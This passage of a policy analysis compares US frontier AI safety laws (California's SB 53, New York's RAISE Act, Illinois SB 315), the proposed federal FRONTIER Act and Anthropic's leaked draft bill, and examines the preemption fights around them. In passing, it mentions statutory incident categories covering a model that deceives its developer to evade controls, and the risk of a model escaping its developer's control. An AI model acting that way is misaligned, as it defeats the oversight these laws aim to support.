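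Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group's report, written by Bommasani and colleagues, did not argue for or against any particular bill. It started from the fact that AI companies know far more about their models than anyone else and publish little of it. In a 2024 index, 14 leading developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects after release.

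The oil industry supplied a warning. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were uncertain. The authors did not accuse AI companies of the same thing, but they concluded that a government needs some way to check what companies report. They called this "trust but verify", and recommended four main ways of doing it:

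- Developers should publish more about their training data, safety and security practices, testing, and effects on society.
- Outsiders should evaluate the models. Companies' terms of service often let them ban researchers who look for safety flaws, so these researchers need legal protection.
- The law should protect whistleblowers, and might cover employees who report dangerous practices that break no law.
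- Governments should collect reports of harm from models in use.

None of the report's eight principles called for a shutdown duty, a ban on dangerous releases or new liability, which made it easier for Scott Wiener to leave out the parts of SB 1047 that opponents had disliked most. The report offered no similar support for leaving out independent checks, because it described transparency alone as insufficient.

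The report also weakened the objection that nobody had evidence of catastrophic risk. According to the report, this evidence had grown since the March draft. In April OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In May Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

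### Five texts compared

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and he used the experts' report to develop it. The table compares the law with SB 1047, both versions of New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315. The Illinois entries are based on summaries of the act by law firms and news outlets.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as enacted | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
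|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers of such models that spent over $100 million on computing to train them | Same as SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers above $500 million in revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes; attorney general could see the full copy | Yes, with redactions | Yes; state officials could see nearly all of it | Yes, with redactions | Yes |
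| Outside audits | Annual, from 2026 | None | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Liability to the state | Fines, damages and court orders | Fines | Fines and court orders | Fines | Fines |
| Shutdown duty | Yes, for copies the developer controls | None | None | None | None in its California template |
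| Limits on release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | None in its California template |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Separate limit for repeat violations |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, some unpaid advisers and officers | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Existing state law only | Existing state law only | Employees, with confidential channels for reports |
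| Status, December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed, then replaced | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Publishing a plan and reporting incidents are the only duties that all five texts place on developers. No text after SB 1047 includes the shutdown duty, and New York removed the limit on releases when it amended its law. California also dropped audits, which Illinois later required.

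SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care, under which a court could have found a developer's efforts inadequate. It instead requires a large developer to write a plan and follow it. According to AGORA's copy of the text, the plan must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the weights and how it manages the risks of using the model internally. A company can meet these requirements with a weak plan, although the plan must be public. If the company changes the plan significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

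Lawfare, a legal news site, points out that these duties formalize what a few developers, such as Anthropic, already did, so careful companies had little to change. The duties mainly affect a company that wants to abandon its safety promises, because it can no longer do so quietly or ignore its safety plan without risking a fine.

SB 53's fines are much smaller than SB 1047's. If a company used $1 billion worth of computing to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect. California can fine a company under it for failing to publish a document, whereas SB 1047's fines would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

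The law fines a company for failing to publish or report required information, making misleading statements or breaking its own plan, not for causing a catastrophe. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization that followed the bill closely, misread this when it calculated that a $1 million fine for an event that kills or injures 50 people comes to $20,000 per life. Victims keep whatever rights they already had to sue.

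Changing the test from computing costs to revenue also exempted some companies from most of the rules. Suppose a start-up has raised $2 billion, has annual revenue of $50 million and spends $150 million on computing to train a model above the threshold. SB 1047 would have applied to it in full. Under SB 53, it would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety plan. SB 53's section on fines covers only large developers, so the start-up would not be fined even if it ignored these duties.

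### Who asked for California's late changes

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the sponsors of SB 53. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. Industry objections had changed along with the bill. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that companies were now complaining about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public.

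An Assembly committee amended the bill on August 29, 2025, and more changes followed on September 5, a week before the final votes. Between them, the late amendments did the following:

- They removed outside audits, which a committee had already postponed to 2030.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They limited the new whistleblower protection to employees responsible for critical safety risks, leaving out contractors.
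- They required companies to report stolen model weights only if the theft led to death or injury.
- They lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

The last change made the law broader. It very likely came from a hearing at which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Wiener why the number was as high as 100.

The whistleblower change is also fairly easy to trace to company pressure. Sunny Gandhi of Encode said in San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. Gandhi defended the compromise, arguing that more people might misuse the protections if too many qualified for them. As a sponsor of the bill, Gandhi had little reason to exaggerate the companies' influence over it.

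OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that follow federal or international rules as complying with the state's, and it got part of what it wanted. The final law lets California's emergency services office accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but only for incident reports, and doesn't mention international rules. The state Chamber of Commerce had objected to making companies explain their redactions, but SB 53 still requires them to describe and justify what they leave out.

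It is not clear who asked for the other changes. Wiener's spokesman said the governor's office, companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics all took part in discussions. Anthropic gave technical help and later endorsed the bill, and Wiener also talked to TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. Wiener said he couldn't remember many of the details, and his office declined to name who had worked on particular edits. The Senate released letters to committees but withheld correspondence with Wiener, as state law allows. Industry pressure probably explains much of the weakening, but nobody outside the negotiations can show who had the audits removed.

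The Assembly approved SB 53 by 57 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. The legislature had also passed SB 1047 comfortably, so Wiener probably weakened the new bill mainly to get Newsom's signature. CPO Magazine reported that Wiener credited the second attempt's success to working more closely with the companies and Newsom's office. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

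### New York's law after its signature

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was in some ways closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) banned risky releases, gave officials access to redacted parts of safety plans and required companies to report dangerous incidents even if no one had been hurt.

The bill also covered some smaller models made by *distillation*, in which a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. It applied to a distilled model if the computing for that model cost more than $5 million and its developer had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. This would have closed part of the gap that Newsom had found in SB 1047, but only for small models from developers above the $100 million threshold.

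Opponents had six months to lobby Governor Hochul. San Francisco Public Press (2026) describes a campaign by Leading the Future, a *super PAC* (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The American Innovators Network, also backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent over $100,000 on online advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the bill would destroy jobs. Of the 79 public comment letters sent to the legislature, 73 had supported the bill.

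Leading the Future and OpenAI both asked Hochul to bring the bill into line with SB 53, and she did so through the chapter amendments. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the bill's entire text. San Francisco Public Press estimates that about 95% of the wording in the provisions New York borrowed matches California's.

State senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored both versions and took part in the negotiations, told San Francisco Public Press that the demand to follow California came from Hochul's office, and that the sponsors had tried and failed to get it dropped. The result also matched a specific request from opponents. Together, these are much better evidence of who wanted what than anything California has released.

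Lobbying may not have changed Hochul's mind. In her signing memo, quoted by DWT, she complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and a governor could reasonably prefer rules that companies already had to follow in California. Donations don't show whether lobbying changed her mind either, because both sides helped her raise money. Assembly member Alex Bores, the bill's other main sponsor and later a candidate for Congress, co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought in nearly $250,000. The investor Ron Conway and the head of the trade group Tech:NYC, who were on the other side, helped her raise money in San Francisco.

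New York kept a few requirements that California lacks. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California only requires them to describe their approach. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator with broad power to write rules, and large developers must help pay for it, according to the bill summary on BillTrack50. The office may be able to use this power to strengthen New York's requirements without another vote in the legislature. Another bill in the New York State Senate (2026) would require the office to review its rules every year and account for new incidents and gaps.

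### Illinois brings back audits

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 on May 22, 2026, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The law closely follows the California and New York template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, but it adds stronger duties to handle employees' safety complaints and prevents local governments from regulating AI.

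The Illinois act's main addition is an annual independent audit. The auditor checks whether the company is complying with the act, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). This is narrower than checking whether a model is safe, and if the company's plan is weak, an auditor may only confirm that the company followed it. But an audit could reveal that a company skipped tests it had promised to run, which would be hard for outsiders to learn from the company's own reports. The aud requirement starts on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), two years before the date California had considered.

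An Illinois audit law may affect how companies behave elsewhere, because a developer will probably have one safety programme for the whole country. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimated the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so leaving all three to avoid the rules would be expensive.

Pritzker also had less reason than Newsom to worry about driving companies away. San Francisco Public Press listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as companies that SB 53 covered in 2025, and described all five as Bay Area companies.

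### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU had a similar dispute while finishing its AI Act in late 2023. France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, and the French open-weight developer Mistral lobbied for lighter rules. The final Act still requires developers to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. Bommasani and colleagues note that the Act exempts open models from its transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk, which suited companies like Mistral. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to fine these developers from August 2026. Most leading developers signed a voluntary code explaining how to comply, but Meta refused.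 Signatories send their safety plans to regulators but don't have to publish them in full, so SB 53 is stricter on that point. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

### Did opponents empty the state laws?

San Francisco Public Press argues that late changes turned California's law from an early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation", and that New York then copied the mistake.

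The theft of a model shows what changed. Suppose someone steals a model's weights and could use them to remove its safeguards, but nobody has been hurt yet:

1. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.
2. The original RAISE Act had nearly the same rule.
3. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't require a report until the theft leads to death or injury.

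By then a warning may be of little use. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, called the theft of weights a "huge, huge red flag" that the authorities should hear about. Gounardes's office said it wrote the original New York rule specifically to close this loophole.

The critics overstate the case in two places, though. One of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 requires no injury. A company must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this substantially increases the risk of a catastrophe and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The statute also protects an employee in a safety role who reasonably believes that a foreseeable catastrophe poses a specific and substantial danger, although San Francisco Public Press says that whistleblowers have no protection before harm occurs. The real loss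 is that SB 53's new protection for reporting dangerous but legal practices doesn't cover engineers outside the safety team, though they can still rely on older law to report that the company is breaking the rules.

The experts' report also supports the critics less than they suggest. Bommasani and colleagues left open whether to protect contractors, though San Francisco Public Press wrote that the report had recommended it. They said that wider coverage would improve accountability but cost companies more. The report gives much stronger support to the complaint about audits, since SB 53 does little to "verify". A company must publish how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing its model, but it can comply by reporting that there were none. The law also does not protect independent researchers from being banned.

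Defenders of SB 53 argue that disclosure should come before stricter rules. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project called the law "evidence-generating policy". He argued that nobody knows yet which harms AI will cause, so companies should disclose what they know, and legislators can use it to write better rules later. This answers the 2024 objection that the science of testing was too immature for strict duties. It is a less convincing defence of the incident rules, because such a policy needs evidence of thefts and failed safeguards even when nobody is hurt, and the law mostly doesn't collect it.

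Defenders also say that nothing stronger could have become law. This is probably true of California and New York, but only because of their governors. Both legislatures had passed stronger bills by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed California's and Hochul made the sponsors replace New York's. In Illinois, the governor was willing to sign an audit requirement, and it became law.

Gounardes said he was "happy" with the final RAISE Act but that it was not the end of the conversation. Illinois is the best evidence that a weak law can lead to a stronger one, since its legislators took California's text and added to it. New York is evidence that a weak law can also weaken a stronger bill. Its legislature had passed such a bill three months before SB 53 became law, and opponents could then ask for California's weaker text instead. Without SB 53, Hochul might have signed something stronger or vetoed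 the bill.

Enforcement could help settle the argument, but as of early December 2026 only California's law is in force. Starting January 1, 2027, the state's emergency services office must publish summaries of incident reports, and its attorney general must publish summaries of whistleblower reports. Both will be anonymous and combine information from different companies, and the underlying reports are exempt from public-records requests. If the first incident summary contains no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing went wrong, companies failed to report incidents, or what happened fell outside the law's definition. New York's first summary is due in January 2028, when Illinois's audit requirement also begins.

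## Federal preemption: replacing state laws with one national rule

Congress could use preemption to undo all three state laws at once, or even to bar states from regulating AI at all. This gives companies a way to defeat state laws without winning in any state. One clause in a federal bill could make the Illinois Senate's lopsided vote for SB 315 irrelevant, even though lobbying in Springfield was unlikely to reverse it.

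Preemption also requires these companies to get a law passed, which is harder than blocking one. They needed only one governor's veto to stop SB 1047, but to preempt its successors they need majorities in both chambers of Congress, usually including 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature.

### Ceilings and floors

A federal *floor* sets a minimum and lets states go further, while a *ceiling* bars stricter state rules. Suppose Congress required AI companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois could still demand reports within 24 hours if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

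A federal rule can be strict or weak whether it sets a ceiling on state laws or a floor under them. A strict ceiling could protect people better than a weak floor, but a ceiling with no federal duties would only stop states from regulating. Much of the argument since 2025 has been about how much federal regulation supporters of a ceiling must offer in exchange for it.

The case for a ceiling goes roughly as follows:

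1. A developer trains one model and offers it in every state, so one state's rules about development affect customers everywhere.
2. Fifty states could demand fifty sets of reports and audits, and some of their rules could contradict each other.
3. Duplicate paperwork is expensive, and contradictory rules could force companies to build separate products for separate states.
4. Congress is responsible for commerce between states.
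5. So Congress should write one rule and bar the states from adding to it.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes most of this argument. The first step is plainly true of frontier models. The second was mostly a forecast in 2026, at least for frontier safety, because only three states had frontier safety laws and all three used much the same template. Where the laws differ, a company can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest. For example, a company that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline would also meet California's 15-day deadline.

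The patchwork of state laws is a much bigger problem for laws on using AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions, and those laws also apply to small companies. But the main federal bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would leave most of them in place and preempt the state laws that conflict least and affect the fewest companies.

Opponents of preemption object that it could remove working state rules before a federal substitute is ready. A bill can cancel state laws the day it is signed, but a federal agency may need a year or more to write regulations and hire people to enforce them. Opponents also doubt that Congress would keep a national rule up to date. California and Illinois went from a transparency law to an audit requirement in under ten months, while Congress had passed no frontier safety law.

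### The moratorium and the executive order

The first serious attempt at preemption offered no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. On May 22, 2025, the House passed the Republicans' main budget bill by 215 to 214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but its provisions have to concern the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money.

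The opposition was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and more than 260 state legislators wrote to Congress against the moratorium. Child-safety and AI safety groups also opposed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt and that Congress should require transparency instead. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version and then backed out.

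On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The count exaggerates how unpopular preemption was, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had clearly lost. Like the critics of SB 1047, the opponents only had to agree that one proposal should fail. A Republican governor could oppose the moratorium because he disliked losing power to Washington, without having any view on catastrophic risk.

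Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, but dropped the idea in early December. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order worked through federal agencies. It told the Justice Department to prepare lawsuits against states. The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the existing federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make developers change a model's outputs.

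The order had less effect than its supporters hoped. The law firm Faegre Drinker reported in 2026 that the commission had not released its explanation, which left states with AI laws waiting for possible legal challenges. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order. Illinois enacted SB 315 seven months after Trump signed the order, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI.

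### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

By then supporters of preemption had started to offer something in return for it. Representative Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept the offer, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lori Trahan agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not from regulating how people use them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and could have faced fines of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. Roll Call pointed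 out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, said the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling". His group advertised against preemption in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. Industry and labour groups also had complaints, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "net-negative as written".

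The sponsors cut it down and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. One co-sponsor, Scott Peters, had signed the House Democrats' letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes him praising the bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Bullock changed his mind and called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

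### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
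| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outsider audit compliance every year |
| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the safety measures are good enough |

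The licensed evaluators are the main new idea. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, an evaluator would have to judge the company's safety plan itself, with access to the company's staff and unredacted records. The evaluator would report at least every six months to the company and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time.

The evaluator would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The science of testing models is still far from putting numbers on these, so a lot would depend on the evaluator's judgement. The company would choose its own evaluator. King expects competition to reward good work, but he notes that developers would avoid evaluators known for being slow or charging more, and a thorough evaluator may well be slower and more expensive. To address this, the bill would require the Commerce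 Department to revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

If a model became dangerous, the Secretary of Commerce could stop it:

1. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral.
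2. The Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model for up to 45 days. The company would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too close.
3. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order.
4. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding.
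5. The company could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years. Even SB 1047 was less strict, because California's attorney general would have had to ask a court to restrict a model.

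The bill is also stricter on stolen models than SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, because a company would have to report the theft of its model weights even if nobody had been hurt. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

### What the states would lose

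The preemption clause would bar states from "adopt[ing] or enforc[ing]" rules that put new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set conditions for what their own governments buy. State attorneys general could also enforce several of the federal rules by suing companies that break them.

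The word "new" in the clause could lead to a dispute over whether it cancels SB 53. A company might argue that it does, and California might reply that SB 53's duties are not new because they existed before the federal act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports the company's reading, since it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kinds of law the clause targets. The clause's three subjects don't obviously include a ban on dangerous releases or a shutdown duty, the parts of SB 1047 that later laws left out. Read literally, the clause might therefore let a state pass a tougher kind of law than the ones it cancels, though developers would certainly challenge such a law in court.

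The clause has no starting date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. The federal duties would begin later. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, for example:

- States would lose the power to enforce their frontier transparency, audit and reporting rules that day.
- The Commerce Department would have until late August to set up a system for receiving incident reports.
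- Large developers would not need a federal safety framework or an audit until March 1, 2028.
- Very large developers would have a year to hire an evaluator after the department licensed the first one with room for a client. If that happened in December 2027, they would have until December 2028.

The objection that preemption would remove state rules too early is correct for this bill. California's requirement to publish a safety plan would have no federal replacement for a year. The gap in audits would be much shorter, because Illinois's audits do not start until January 2028. Congress could close both gaps by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin. The bill's supporters would lose little from that delay if their goal is a single national rule.

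The sponsors also dropped the three-year limit that was in their June draft. The new clause covers fewer subjects but never expires. An expiry date would have forced supporters to find a second majority to renew it, as with Europe's temporary scanning law. The Under Secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, so regulation could only reduce the number of companies covered. That number would grow only if more companies crossed the thresholds. King, who supports the bill, wants officials to be able to lower the computing threshold too, because a more efficient developer might build an equally dangerous model with less computing.

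### The Senate talks stall

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In the Senate, Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. In early September, sources told Gold (2026) that the Senate bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

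The momentum lasted less than a week. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns about the talks and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Trahan, Peters and a few other Democrats had accepted preemption as a condition of a deal, while Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described others in the party as pursuing much more sweeping rules.

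Republican leaders doubted that a law was needed. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could "self-police", and Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". Thune wasn't sure his own bill would make any progress. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted to pass a much smaller bill on shutdown switches. He told Everett and Gold (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that passing a broader AI bill before the midterms would be impossible.

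Cantwell objected that the federal rules would be too weak to justify barring states from setting stricter ones, while Johnson objected to having federal rules. A stricter bill might have satisfied Cantwell but would have appealed even less to Johnson. Both were willing to accept no deal, which left the state laws in force.

Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a report by the Washington outlet Punchbowl that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The report relied on unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence that a single company delayed a Senate deal.

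### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a bill of its own. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, and the strongest objections came from people who usually want AI companies to face more regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
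|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence, which the government can revoke | Certify themselves and register |
| Stopping a dangerous model | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order, and a court can review a final one | The Commerce Department must persuade a court first |
| Stricter standards later | Commerce can update its requirements for safety frameworks and evaluators | Only Congress can add them |
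| State laws | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Does the same, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risks |

Bullock predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft let developers pay evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the result. That rule would stop a company from buying a particular finding, but an evaluator who hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The idea of private evaluators came partly from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had proposed it with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in 2023. In their version, the government would license the evaluators.

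The rules for blocking a model caused even more anger. The government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours. The Commerce Department would then have to build its own case and take it to a federal judge, who would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and noted that it did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

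Calvin also argued, fairly convincingly, that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Today a state can pass a law against dangerous releases or ask its own courts to restrict a model. The draft would take away both options and leave only one federal department able to act, and that department would have to go through a judge.

There is a reasonable case for involving judges. The Trump administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security, and in March 2026 the company won a preliminary court victory against that label. That experience gives Anthropic grounds to fear an official who can shut down its product by signing an order. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had supported SB 1047, thought this fear explained the draft, and that Anthropic worried more about the government misusing rules against Anthropic than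 about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. But the FRONTIER Act would address the same fear less drastically, by putting time limits on the Secretary's orders and forbidding any other federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The main difference is that, while a court decides, a model could be off under the FRONTIER Act but would normally stay on under Anthropic's draft.

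Hashim acknowledged that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including security at AI companies and the risks of using AI to automate AI research. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc reported that Anthropic would rewrite part of the bill. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

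Organized technologists criticized this bill for not going far enough, whereas in the fights over Clipper, SOPA and SB 1047 they had said that a proposal went too far. Their target was Anthropic, which had helped Wiener weaken SB 1047 and later endorsed SB 53. They got a promise of changes within days, much faster than Wiener's opponents did in 2024. Anthropic may have been easier to persuade than a legislator because its reputation depends on the approval of people like Calvin and Bullock. A promise to rewrite a draft is also easy to make, and its value depends on what the next version says.

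### The position in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith expects state laws to keep differing but sees a chance of a federal standard. House plans that emerged in November would preserve stronger state laws, making the federal rule a minimum.

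A Democratic majority makes a ceiling without serious federal duties very unlikely. Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, has said she wants strong standards and independent testing. But Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever they pass. A floor would have trouble attracting those Republicans because companies would have to follow new federal rules on top of the state ones. The most likely bargain is still some version of the FRONTIER Act, with a ceiling in exchange for real oversight, though Trump has shown no sign of wanting the oversight.

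The two sides still disagreed about preemption on December 2, when a state legislator from Utah, a representative of the technology industry and a privacy advocate debated it, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins.

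## Which coalitions won, and what studies of lobbying show

Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, told Jarvis and Martin the lesson he drew from the fight over key escrow: "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins". He said privacy groups are nowhere near as formidable without industry, and he doubted that "a bunch of lefties" and academics could have beaten key escrow on their own.

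Baker also said that the combination is "at least" a formidable force, which would be true of almost any result. A version that the cases could contradict has two parts:

- If the main technology companies affected by a proposal and the main digital-rights groups both oppose it until the final decision, the proposal is usually killed.
- If the groups oppose it without most of those companies, it usually passes in some form.

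| Proposal | Technology companies | Civil-society groups | Independent experts | Users mobilized? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key escrow, 1993–97 | Mostly against, though many nominally cooperated | Against | Mostly against | A petition | Killed |
| CALEA, 1994 | Negotiated | Split | Little visible role | Little | Reshaped |
| SOPA and PIPA, 2011–12 | Against | Against | Against DNS blocking | Yes, in millions | Killed |
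| Burr–Feinstein draft, 2016 | Against | Against | Against | Little | Killed |
| FOSTA, 2018 | Split | Digital-rights groups against | Little visible role | Little | Passed |
| Australian encryption law, 2018 | Against | Against | Against | Little | Passed |
| EU's Article 17, 2019 | Main platforms against | Digital-rights groups against | Critical of filters | Yes, in millions | Passed, with safeguards |
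| British scanning power, 2023 | Encrypted apps against | Digital-rights groups against | Mostly against | Little | Passed, use postponed |
| British order to Apple, 2025–26 | Apple against | Against | Mostly against | No | Narrowed, still in court |
| EU message scanning, 2022–26 | Encrypted apps against | Digital-rights groups against | Mostly against | Some | Narrowed, still in talks |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Mostly against | Divided | Divided | Little | Killed |
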